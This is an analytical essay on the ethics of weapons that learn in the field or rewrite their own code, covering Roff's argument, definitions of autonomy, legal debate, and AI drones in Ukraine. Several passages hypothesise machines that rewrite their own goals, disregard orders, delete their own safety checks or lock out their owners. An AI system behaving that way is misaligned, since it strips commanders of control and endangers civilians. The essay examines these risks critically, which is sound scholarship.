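# Do Weapons That Learn and Write Their Own Code Raise New Ethical Problems?

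## What is a learning weapon, and how did the question arise?

A learning weapon is one whose behaviour comes partly from data or experience, not wholly from instructions a person wrote. Armed forces have long used weapons that work without a person firing them. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, and a warship's close-in defence gun fires at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could. Engineers decided how those weapons would behave before anyone fielded them. A weapon with software that learns could behave differently in its tenth week of service than in its first because of what happened in between. If its software could also write code, the weapon could alter its own program. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether such weapons raise new kinds of ethical problems or only worsen those that mines and homing missiles already raise.

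Heather Roff, a political theorist who had held posts at the University of Denver and the US Air Force Academy, raised roughly this question on 27 February 2016, when she asked about "learning weapons with perfect self-generating code" and added that she could not fully answer. Her essay appeared on the Ethical War Blog, run by a Stockholm research centre on the ethics of war, and OxPol, a politics blog at the University of Oxford, republished it. In the same year, the political scientist Horowitz (2016) asked in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* whether autonomous weapons raise unique ethical questions. That is a different question, because a weapon can be autonomous without learning anything.

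### The robot that got out

Roff's example of an unpredictable learner is Gaak, a two-foot robot at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, South Yorkshire. Gaak was a "predator" in an exhibition of "living robots", where some machines hunted others for their battery power. In June 2002 it spent fifteen minutes unattended. It moved along a barrier, found a gap and went through. In Roff's telling, it then crossed a car park to the M1 motorway, where a motorist almost hit it.

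The newspaper report from the time is tamer and doesn't mention a motorway. In *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition*, Higgens (2002) wrote that Gaak was in a small makeshift paddock outside the arena when Noel Sharkey, the professor running the experiment, turned his back on it. The robot forced its way out, went down an access slope and through the front door, and reached the entrance to the car park, where a visitor nearly ran it over. Sharkey, who later became a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, said at the time that the robots were perfectly harmless, but that they were getting more intelligent by the day and Gaak's feat had "surprised us all".

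The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, published before the show opened, explained how robots such as Gaak would learn. Each robot carried computerised "genes", settings that fixed where, when and how quickly it moved. Periodically, staff would program half the genes from each of the two robots with the most energy into another robot, which would replace the weakest. The plan was to repeat this for two years. Much of the learning therefore took place between generations, when people copied genes from one robot to another, much as a breeder improves a line of dogs.

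Neither report establishes that Gaak had learned anything in the arena that helped it through the gap. A robot with fixed instructions to keep moving and follow walls might also find its way out of a flimsy pen and down a slope. The incident is decent evidence that a simple machine can surprise its builders, but Roff needs to show that learning caused the surprise, and the incident is weak evidence for that.

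### Roff's argument

The essay is short and moves fast. Set out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Learning machines are unpredictable. Gaak was primitive by the standards of 2016 and still got away from its makers.
2. A weapon that learns while deployed keeps changing and developing new capacities, so nobody can adequately test, verify or validate it.
3. Such a weapon also needs a steady supply of fresh sensor data, and an enemy could feed it false data in order to hijack it.
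4. Engineers are working on a remedy, software that generates and checks its own code (Roff's example is a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency), and a learning weapon will probably carry it.
5. Put these together and the result is a machine that can choose which orders to follow, or at the very least which sub-tasks to pursue under a general order.
6. A machine that can change its sub-goals may one day begin to change the goals themselves.
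7. Once that happens, war, and the moral evaluation of killing in war, has passed out of human hands.

Roff's argument depends most on the step from sub-goals to goals, but she gives that step the least support, a single sentence hedged with "may" and "one day." From it she draws two opposite fears, that such machines would follow unjust orders and that they would refuse just ones.

She adds that nobody knows how quickly a self-improving system would improve in a complex environment, or in what direction. She points to the laboratory DeepMind, whose software had learned to play Atari video games almost overnight and whose Go program, AlphaGo, was about to face the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind had ruled out military use of its work, but she reasons that others are probably building the same thing. She also expects armed learning machines to spread to groups other than states, as drones have.

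Roff writes that there was "no evidence" of learning weapons in combat at the time, though armed forces did have missiles with automatic target correlation. A crew loads a picture of a chosen target into the missile's computer. The missile flies to the area, scans it, and attacks when the view from its sensors matches the picture. Roff says these missiles raise worries of their own, but targeting without a preloaded picture troubles her more. She concludes, more mildly than her argument suggests, that creating machines capable of deciding their own actions in war is "at least morally questionable".

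### Written rules and learned behaviour

Whether the argument works depends on what "learning" means in a machine, and the word covers several different arrangements.

A conventional program is a list of instructions. To make a weapon home in on a certain radar, an engineer measures that radar's signal and writes an instruction such as "If the frequency is between these two values and the pulses repeat at this rate, steer toward the source; otherwise, keep circling." Anyone who later wants to know why the weapon dived on a particular truck can find the instruction that caused it.

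Written rules work badly where nobody can describe the target exactly. No engineer can spell out, in terms of the brightness of pixels, what separates a radar truck from a fuel tanker seen at an angle in the rain. For that sort of job engineers use a model, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The formula turns an image into a score, for instance the probability that the image contains a radar truck. At first the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. The engineers then run through thousands of pictures that people have labelled, and after each batch a training procedure measures how wrong the scores were and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

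$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one weight, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. After enough repetitions the scores become good, although nobody has written a rule for telling trucks from tankers. The ability to distinguish the two vehicles is spread across the weights, so an engineer learns almost nothing about it by reading the weights one by one.

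Training can stop before the weapon enters service. Engineers freeze the model's weights, test it and load it onto the weapon, and from then on the same picture always gets the same score. The weapon can still turn, track a target and remember the position of a truck that passed a minute ago, but the relation between what it has sensed and what it does stays as it was during testing. AlphaGo is a poor example of the dangers of learning during use, because DeepMind trained it beforehand and did not let it learn during the match in which it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

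The alternative is to leave the training procedure running in the field, so that each mission changes the weights again. Lawyers call this "in situ learning" and engineers call it "online learning". Nobody is there to label the pictures, as someone would in the laboratory, so the designers must supply a substitute for the right answer that the weapon's own sensors can measure, such as whether a radar signal stopped after a strike. But the signal may also stop because the weapon hit the wrong thing and the radar's crew, a mile away, heard the explosion and switched off. The update then makes the weapon more likely to repeat the mistake.

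### One munition in four versions

Two rules of the law of war are relevant to any such mistake. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, Martin (2025) describes the judgement that proportionality requires as complex, contextual and sophisticated.

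Roff says that a human commander must apply these rules, taking precautions and weighing proportionality in each attack, and that the weapon cannot do this for the commander. She is quoted in an article about her work by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it, destroying itself. A commander might send a group of them to destroy enemy radar vehicles. Engineers could build the munition in four ways.

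| Version | What can change | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule | Nothing in use; people can issue a new program | Between missions | The engineers who write the rules and the officers who approve them |
| Frozen | Nothing in use; people can retrain the model | Between missions | The people who choose the new data, test the result and approve it |
| Field-learning | The weights | During missions | People decide beforehand how updating works and how far it may go; nobody approves each update |
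| Self-rewriting | The program itself | During missions | People decide beforehand which parts may change and what checks new code must pass; nobody need read it before it runs |

Suppose the enemy switches its radars to a new signal on the second day of fighting and parks them among television vans, which carry similar-looking aerials.

The fixed-rule munition has a list of known signals. The new one is not on it, so the munition circles until its fuel runs out. That is a military failure and, for the people in the vans, a harmless one. (The rules could just as easily be bad ones. If a van's transmitter happened to match an entry on the list, every munition in the batch would dive on it, on the second day exactly as on the first.)

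The frozen munition still scores the unfamiliar scene, because its model scores whatever the sensors pick up. If the score is wrong, the munition will make the same error each time that scene comes up. Afterwards people can collect the recordings, label them, retrain the model and load a new version. In the United States, a substantial change to the algorithm would require senior officials to review the weapon again under the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

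The field-learning munition cannot learn from its own hit because it blows itself up. It has to learn during the search or pass its results by data link to the munitions still in the air. Suppose it passes on its results, and three early strikes land on radars parked beside vans. The signals stop, and the update raises the score for anything with the same kind of aerial. By the afternoon, the remaining munitions are diving on vans they would have ignored in the morning. Although no one chose that change, someone chose to count a silenced signal as a success, and someone approved a weapon that would update on it.

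The self-rewriting munition could write a new routine to detect the new signal. It could also delete a routine that checks the vehicle's shape, if the check slows the search and its designers' tests do not require it. A field-learning munition only changes numbers inside a program that people wrote, and the update rule given above stays fixed, whereas a self-rewriting munition can replace the formula and, if its designers allow it, the update rule too. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a large enough change in the weights can alter behaviour as much as new code would.

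A commander could require any of the four munitions to send back a picture and wait for a person to approve the strike, or could let any of them dive without approval.

### What counts as "autonomous"

The official American definition depends on that last choice. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The wording dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared that version with the newer one and found that the newer one drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. The definition does not depend on whether the weapon learns. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the American categories are based on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than on how sophisticated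 the technology is, and that no agreed international definition exists. If the munition can dive without an operator's approval, all four versions are autonomous weapons under the American definition, including the one with a plain list of signals.

Roff (2015) used the word differently. Her article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, is about whether a state may go to war at all if it plans to fight with such weapons. She described them as "capable of learning and adapting" to changing circumstances and of making firing decisions on their own. She took part of that wording from a 2011 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war. By 2016 the ICRC's definition covered any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and no longer included learning.

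People use "autonomous weapon" in two senses, so they can argue without actually disagreeing. One person says that autonomous weapons can't be tested because they never stop changing. Another replies that navies have run autonomous weapons for decades and tested them successfully. Both can be right if the first means weapons that learn in the field and the second means weapons that follow fixed rules.

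Governments have added to the confusion. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations, of which only two, the French and the Chinese, mention learning. France described future systems that would "most likely possess self-learning capabilities", since no one could program in advance for everything that happens in a battle. China listed five basic characteristics: lethality, no human control during the whole task, no way to stop the device once started, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution", by which the device learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, a ban on such weapons would not cover the field-learning munition if it could be switched off.

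Taddeo and Blanchard think the American and ICRC definitions are wrong to leave out learning, because adaptation causes much of the unpredictability that creates problems for testing and responsibility. This is a good reason to pay attention to learning, but a less persuasive reason to include it in the definition of "autonomous". Drawing on computer science, they call a system autonomous if it can change its internal state without another agent's direct intervention, and adaptable if it can also change its "transition rules", the rules by which it passes from one state to the next. A landmine is automatic because it only reacts to a trigger. Their own definition does not fully follow their argument, since a weapon must be autonomous to meet it but need not be adaptable, so both rule-based and learning systems can qualify.

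The terms are clearer when kept separate. An "autonomous" weapon is then one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whether or not it goes on learning. Taddeo and Blanchard report Roff's later complaint that even "select" is unclear, since it may or may not include detecting the target, and if a person does the detecting, much of the ethical difficulty goes away. The American wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In late July, with the update still pending, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people routinely conflate the various terms.

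### Three capacities in one machine

In her OxPol essay, Roff describes a "very dangerous machine" that learns while deployed, generates and checks its own code, and resists outside interference. She treats these three abilities as a package, though engineers can build any one without the other two.

The field-learning munition adjusts its weights, but it runs on a program that people wrote and that a competent enemy might hack. Another munition might regenerate parts of its software to close a security hole without learning anything about targets. Roff grants that the DARPA software does not learn in the way Gaak did. A missile with fixed rules can resist interference very well if it accepts only encrypted commands.

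Roff's fears arise from different features of the weapon. The fear that nobody can test it comes from its changing after the test, by whatever means. The fear that nobody can stop it depends on its resisting interference from its own side as well as from the enemy. A munition that checks a cryptographic key, for example, will turn back when its own side sends the recall signal and ignore the same signal from anyone else. Being "virtually unhackable", in Roff's phrase, is alarming only if the weapon also shuts out its owners, and her essay gives no reason to expect that from secure code alone.

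Some of her questions do not depend on the package. She asks what a learning weapon would use to identify combatants, whether faces, gestures or signs of intention, and whether it would be more or less reliable than an average soldier. Both questions apply equally to the frozen munition, because its makers also had to choose how it identifies combatants and its errors would kill the same people.

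## What would make an ethical problem new?

People who disagree about whether learning weapons raise new ethical problems often mean different things by "new". Philosophers had a similar argument about computers from the 1980s onward. Some thought computing had created moral problems of its own, while others thought it had put old ones, such as theft and snooping, in a different setting.

### The quarrel over computers

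The philosopher James Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, observed that computers let people do things they could not do before, and that people often have no rules, or only poor ones, for these new choices. He called this a policy vacuum. Moor thought that simply applying an ethical theory usually fails to fill it, because people also lack a clear idea of what they are dealing with and so can't tell which of their principles apply.

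The best example is software, which Deborah Johnson discusses in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*. Lawyers already had copyright for writings and patents for inventions, and a program resembled both. It also resembled a series of mental steps that a person could in principle work through unaided, in which case perhaps nobody should own it. Johnson held that lawyers partly made software what it is by deciding how to treat it, rather than finding a correct answer that already existed. Software raised the old issue of ownership for a new kind of thing, but she saw no need for a new moral theory. She described the problems of computing as "new species of traditional moral issues".

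Walter Maner went further in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, first published in 1996. He wanted computer ethics to be a separate field, and thought it could be one only if it had unique problems. According to the abstract, some issues are unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". Maner concluded that people have to find new principles and even new values where no comparison from outside computing helps.

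Herman Tavani, who reviewed the debate in 2002, objected to that step. A technology can have unique features and raise ethical issues without raising any unique ethical issue. Nobody could release a computer virus before there were computers, but releasing one is wrong for the familiar reason that it wrecks other people's property. It is easy to make the same mistake about weapons, by assuming that because learning in the field is a striking technical property, it must raise new ethical issues.

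### Three senses of "new"

The computing dispute suggests three meanings of the word, and it helps to give each a name.

A problem is *unprecedented* if it could not exist without the technology. Maner claimed that some problems of computing are of this kind. The field-learning munitions may raise one, because a data link can copy one munition's wrong lesson about television vans to all the others in the air, whereas a soldier who reaches a wrong conclusion has to persuade the rest of the platoon. Tavani's objection applies here too, since the copying may be only a new way of killing civilians by mistake.

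A problem is *unsettled* if existing principles cannot tell people what to do about it. Armed forces have rules for equipment, which officials approve as a design and then expect to behave the same way every time. They have other rules for soldiers, whom officers train, watch and correct throughout their service. A field-learning munition is equipment, but its behaviour changes the way a recruit's does. Officials who treat it as equipment will overlook those changes, while officials who treat it as a recruit will wrongly assume that it understands orders. Somebody will have to decide which rules apply, as lawyers and judges did for software. Heyns (2017), a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, made a similar point about autonomous weapons in general, describing "death by algorithm" as a new case that challenges assumptions built into the world's ethical, legal and religious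 systems.

A problem is *overgrown* if it is old but has become too big for the safeguards that used to contain it. Johnson points out that a business could always have recorded every sale and every movement of its staff, at great cost, and that computers made the recording effortless. The weapons example is a small missile called LOCAAS. Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, says that the US military developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It did not learn, but it could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. The tests succeeded, but it was never fielded because Pentagon leaders feared that it would hit the wrong thing, especially on longer missions over larger areas. Soldiers have always hit the wrong target now and then, but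 the damage used to be limited because someone had looked at the target area recently. Every extra mile and minute weakened that protection.

The right remedy depends on the sense in which a problem is new. Shorter missions and smaller search areas would help with an overgrown problem, but would do little for an unsettled one, where people don't yet agree what rule the weapon should follow.

### How much the machine takes over

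Horowitz argues that whether autonomous weapons raise unique questions depends on how much of the fighting people hand over to them. He divides the weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems.

Horowitz's example of a munition is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering missile that detects and destroys a certain type of radar. A person launches it, presumably with enough information to justify doing so. He therefore sees no significant ethical difference between an autonomous munition and a semi-autonomous one, "or arguably even a bullet". The Harpy will hit a radar on a school roof as readily as one on a military base, but it does so predictably.

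A platform is a ship or aircraft that picks targets and fires munitions at them. Horowitz imagines a Reaper drone that, once activated by a person, flies around the world looking for particular people to kill. He thinks the serious questions begin with platforms, because the machine now calculates whether to use force, and more can go wrong the more it has to discriminate between possible targets. The setting matters a lot, so he worries less about a platform that attacks ships on a clear battlefield, or guards a fixed position, than about one that hunts insurgents.

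An operational system would plan a campaign in place of commanders and their staff, and might even decide whether to fight. In 2016, Horowitz knew of no such system, even in research. He feared that people would stop feeling responsible for the deaths such a plan caused.

Learning hardly features in this scheme except at the top, where Horowitz imagines machine learning replacing a general staff. A Harpy that learned in the field would still count as a munition and so fall into the least worrying class. Yet he was relaxed about the Harpy because it doesn't run a complicated algorithm that makes it inherently unpredictable, and that would no longer be true if its weights changed during missions. He also expects armed forces to avoid munitions they can't control, which may be right but is a prediction about how prudent they will be.

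### The case for continuity

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that many landmines and sea mines already fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, if going off when a target arrives counts as "selecting" it. They expect automation to advance from there in small steps. A robot might first spot enemy weapons and alert an operator, who decides whether to shoot. A later one might shoot unless the operator vetoes it, and one after that might shoot without consulting the operator unless the expected civilian damage exceeds a set level. It is hard to say at which step a new moral problem would appear. Malfunction, misuse and the temptation to go to war too readily are "not unique to autonomous weapons", they write, because artillery and missiles bring the same dangers. But they concede that autonomous weapons have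 special features, and they mention machine self-learning, in a parenthesis, as one source of unpredictable effects.

Another lawyer, Kevin Jon Heller (2023), makes a fuller version of the argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The ICRC had objected that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when, and so does not apply any intention to each attack. Heller replies that the same is true of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, which pursues any submarine within range, and of CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It is also true of soldiers who shoot at a suspected enemy position to see whether anyone shoots back. He says militaries have done these things for decades without ethical objection.

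Precedents at sea, such as the CAPTOR mine, relied on conditions that don't exist in a town. Work explains that CAPTOR carried an extremely low risk of hitting the wrong thing because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

The precedents are also weapons that never change. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* reports that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and that the software is often essentially deterministic. Heller's argument depends on this fixed behavior more than he acknowledges. He argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them before activation, so whenever one kills, a person has decided to kill. One of his footnotes quotes the lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti,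 who assume that such a machine cannot alter its algorithms in a way comparable to human learning. But a munition that has taught itself to dive on television vans is not carrying out a rule that anyone gave it.

Heller's fallback, quoted from Tim McFarland, is that a machine that works out its own responses is still following its programming, whether or not anyone could have foreseen those responses. That is correct, but it makes "a person decided to kill" a much weaker claim. The torpedo's crew decided to sink submarines, whereas the people behind the munition decided to attack radars and approved a method of learning that led the munition to the vans.

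### The reply, and Heller's answer

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reject comparisons with the torpedo and the mine because the weapons that worry them would identify targets from a much broader set of signs and act on them with far more independence. They add that a soldier who fires on an area without knowing who is there still understands what it is to kill someone. They also point to Project Maven, an American targeting system whose users were formally in charge but could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

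Schwarz and Renic say that autonomous weapons replicate older moral and legal challenges and in many cases intensify them, which makes the problem an old one that has grown. Schwarz put it more bluntly in 2026 on Voices: The EISA Podcast's *What is...the Role of Automation in War?*, where she called the present generation of AI warfare "not new at all" and traced it to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s. She and Heller are therefore closer on whether the problem has a history than the tone of their exchange suggests, but they disagree about whether its growth makes it intolerable.

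Heller (2025) answers in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* by comparing the weapons with soldiers. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it would obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers would. He grants that weapons may not meet this standard for close fighting in dense cities for decades, if ever. Soldiers make errors too, he replies to critics who object to the machines' unpredictable errors, and no training prepares soldiers for everything. He asks what the moral argument is against a machine whose errors kill fewer civilians.

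Heller's comparison with soldiers suits learning weapons better than the torpedo did, because soldiers also change with experience. But the comparison needs an error rate, and the rate engineers measure may be out of date within days if the weapon keeps learning in the field. Soldiers rarely change that fast, and they never all change in the same direction at once.

### The comparison check

Each side in this debate picks the comparison that suits it. A fairer method is to compare the learning weapon with a mine, a homing torpedo, a war dog and a human soldier, and ask which of them already raise the problem.

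| | Can strike a target that no person has picked out | Keeps learning in service | Understands what killing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes, whoever steps on it | No | No |
| Homing torpedo | Yes, within its range | No | No |
| War dog | Yes, once off the leash | Yes | No |
| Human soldier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Field-learning weapon | Yes | Yes | No |

If the mine or the torpedo already raises a problem, learning is not the cause, because neither weapon changes in use. If the problem first arises with both the dog and the soldier, it comes from fighting with anything that learns, which armies have long experience of. If the dog raises it but the soldier doesn't, the cause is learning without understanding. A problem that none of the four raises may be unprecedented. It is still worth checking whether a frozen weapon, which has stopped learning, raises it too. If it does, the cause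 is behaviour that nobody wrote down rather than further learning in the field.

The dog is the closest match in the table. It learns from every patrol, its handler cannot inspect what it has learned, and it may bite the wrong man. Armies accept this because the handler knows the animal and is usually nearby, and because one dog can hurt only so many people. These limits do not apply to a munition that is many miles away and shares what it learns with fifty others.

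A problem that matches an older one is not new, but it may still be unacceptable. Most states, for example, have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The check compares only kinds of problems, so anyone who suspects that an old problem has grown also needs to measure its size.

### Trying it on pity

Critics of autonomous weapons often object that machines feel no pity. Human Rights Watch, in a passage Heller quotes, calls compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians.

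The complaint that a weapon feels no pity applies just as much to mines and torpedoes, which never change. Soldiers sometimes let a man go because he has children, but a dog won't, even if it is fond of its handler. Heller retells the philosopher Michael Walzer's story about British troops at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in plain view. They talked it over and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant told them they should have killed him, since his friends would now learn where the trenches were.

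It is hard to establish how often pity saves anyone. Heller says pity is irrelevant to a bombardier at 25,000 feet and cannot prevent killing by mistake. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Work attributes to it about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Anderson and colleagues add that much of the law of war exists to deal with soldiers' other emotions, such as fear and anger. These are fair points, but casualty figures cannot measure how many people are alive because a soldier chose not to fire.

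The lack of pity is therefore not new, though it may become more widespread. A torpedo cannot search a house, but infantry can, and they can also hold their fire. If machines take over that work, more killing will happen with nobody present who might relent. Schwarz made a similar point on Voices: The EISA Podcast, where she said that the possibility of not killing shrinks as human awareness leaves the chain of engagement. The size of that effect depends on how many soldiers the machines replace, and where. A weapon that learns in the field has no less pity than one that stopped learning before it was deployed.

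Learning does affect the restraints built into a weapon as substitutes for pity. Engineers might train a weapon to hold fire when it detects raised hands, but one that keeps learning in the field could stop doing so unless its designers had locked that behavior. Mines and torpedoes don't change in this way, but soldiers can also lose their restraint in a long war, although they lose it one at a time.

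## Do any weapons keep learning once fielded?

Nothing made public by December 2026 shows a weapon retraining itself in combat. Roff wrote in 2016 that there was "no evidence" of learning weapons in combat, and this still holds for machines that learn while deployed, which is what she meant. It is out of date for weapons trained beforehand, which now fly over Ukraine in large numbers. Their makers retrain them so often that a Russian tank crew might struggle to tell them from weapons that learn while deployed.

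### What is in service

Weapons that follow fixed rules are the oldest and best documented. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, lists mines, certain loitering munitions, close-in guns and active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. None of these needs machine learning. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use them where there are no civilians, and an operator watches and can call off the attack. The ICRC also lists current military trends, including swarms and the spread of AI into targeting. Learning after activation is not among those trends, but the ICRC later discusses it as a legal danger because it thinks a weapon whose functioning changes during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

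The growth has been in weapons that do not keep learning once fielded. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. By September 2026 Ukrainian units were striking targets with more than 70 types of system that use AI or computer vision, according to *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such features.

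A person still picks the target for most of these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons. The pilot clicks on a vehicle, and the drone stays locked on and keeps flying even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in a decent camera. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10-20 per cent to 70-80 per cent. One add-on kit, ZIR, is a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap, with a pretrained model that finds targets and locks on from a kilometre away. It recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as minivans and civilian cars. A drone has to recognise a minivan to spare it, but someone could also use that ability to attack one.

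Some tracking software adjusts itself in flight, updating its model of the target with each new video frame so that it can follow a truck as the truck turns. This is a very limited form of learning. It lasts for seconds, applies to one object that a pilot has chosen, and ends when the drone explodes.

CSIS reports that AI on Ukrainian battlefields is limited, for now, to basic object recognition and tracking. Just before that, it describes machine learning that lets a system learn from each operation and refine its responses over time, but this passage is better read as an account of what the technology could do. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, reports that drones with machine learning can carry out the tasks people trained them for but cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning.

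There is no public case of a weapon that rewrites its own code being used in combat, although AI now writes a lot of ordinary software and some malware.

### What secrecy could hide

A weapon that learns in the field could exist in secret, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. A munition that had changed its model's weights would look just like one that hadn't, and most of the evidence would be destroyed when it exploded. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones so that Russia cannot copy it from wreckage. That encryption would also keep an independent investigator from reading the software.

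*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flying the X-62A, an American test jet, carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights in April 2026. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin announced this on 4 August. They were glad to publicise the programme but still took more than three months to do so, which suggests that a classified weapon could stay hidden for years.

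Public surveys don't always record whether a system keeps learning, either. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list 26 military AI systems from public information, 14 of them deployed. They give each system's use and status, but not whether it goes on learning.

Drone companies compete for customers and usually advertise their selling points, and thousands of soldiers handle mass-produced drones. The lack of evidence that these drones keep learning once fielded is therefore a fairly good reason to think they don't. It is a much weaker reason to rule out such a weapon in a small classified programme.

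### How a lesson reaches the fleet

Learned behaviour usually gets to the front by way of people on the ground. Ukraine has described its version in unusual detail.

Drone makers can train models on video from Ukraine's unmanned systems, which produce more than 50,000 streams a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, published in October 2026. Avengers, a defence ministry team, set standards for labelling the footage and built a shared collection with help from volunteers and companies. The collection now holds more than five million labelled frames. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height, and train its model inside the ministry's protected system.

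Most makers start with a free open-source model and retrain it on classified combat footage, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone, according to Breaking Defense's (2025) account of the CSIS study. Small models suit the drones' cheap onboard chips. CSIS adds that several specialised models analyse drone footage more accurately than a single large one.

The Avengers team then tests its models on a separate set of pictures that no model has trained on. For a given Russian tank, the set includes pictures of it in other colours, in camouflage, behind bushes and under an anti-drone net. Manufacturers can also test equipment at a proving ground called the Iron Range, which hosted more than 550 tests in its first year.

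The clearest timetable for updating a fielded system comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for approaching drones and missiles but isn't itself a weapon. When a new type of drone or missile appears, the team needs about a week to gather enough recordings to train the model. Engineers then upgrade all the stations remotely so they can recognise the new sound.

Secrecy slows this loop for allies. In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign government to gain access to the Avengers platform. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine releases the data late and without identifying details, and that British firms cannot download it. A model trained under those conditions will presumably get examples of a new Russian disguise after the Ukrainians do.

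### A jet that changed between flights

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test software, shows how quickly engineers can update AI agents between flights. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights. Engineers could swap one set of algorithms for another in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and one team could update its agents from flight data and fly them again within hours.

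The following year the aircraft fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, closing to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The team, not the AI, changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, as Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit with a separate switch to disconnect the AI, and they never needed it during the dogfights. The team could move so fast largely because of that switch, but a loitering munition has no pilot aboard to use one.

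The technique is spreading to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of a group of converted F-16s under human supervision. DARPA describes the aircraft as infrastructure for developing combat AI quickly and at scale.

Shield AI, an American company that took part in the dogfight project, wants soldiers to be able to change what an aircraft does without waiting for engineers to recode it. Schaefer (2026), in *Autonomy at the Speed of the Mission*, describes operators doing this by stating their intent, talking to the aircraft and giving examples. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and much of it describes capabilities the company says it is still building. During a mission the aircraft may adjust its plans, but only within bounds that people set beforehand. The model "does not retrain itself during the mission", and any new version has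 to pass evaluation before release. Shield AI explicitly rules out learning in flight even though it sells adaptability and had good reason to advertise it.

Schaefer's example makes it harder to separate frozen systems from changing ones, though. The aircraft carries a large model that reads sensor data together with the mission's context and earlier observations, then recommends where to look next. Its weights stay fixed, but its recommendation about the same truck may differ in the second hour because the input now includes the record of the first hour. Engineers call a strong form of this "in-context learning". Testers have to vary the history as well as the picture. Clearing the record undoes the change, but it would not undo an update to the weights.

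### Why engineers freeze the model

Three difficulties stand in the way of learning on board, besides the lack of anyone to label the pictures.

First, new learning can erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model stores all its skills in the same weights, and the basic training procedure doesn't protect skills learned from images no longer in its training data. A munition that trained itself for a week over snow could become excellent at spotting radars in snow but worse at telling them from fuel tankers in mud, and it would have no way to detect the decline until the snow thawed.

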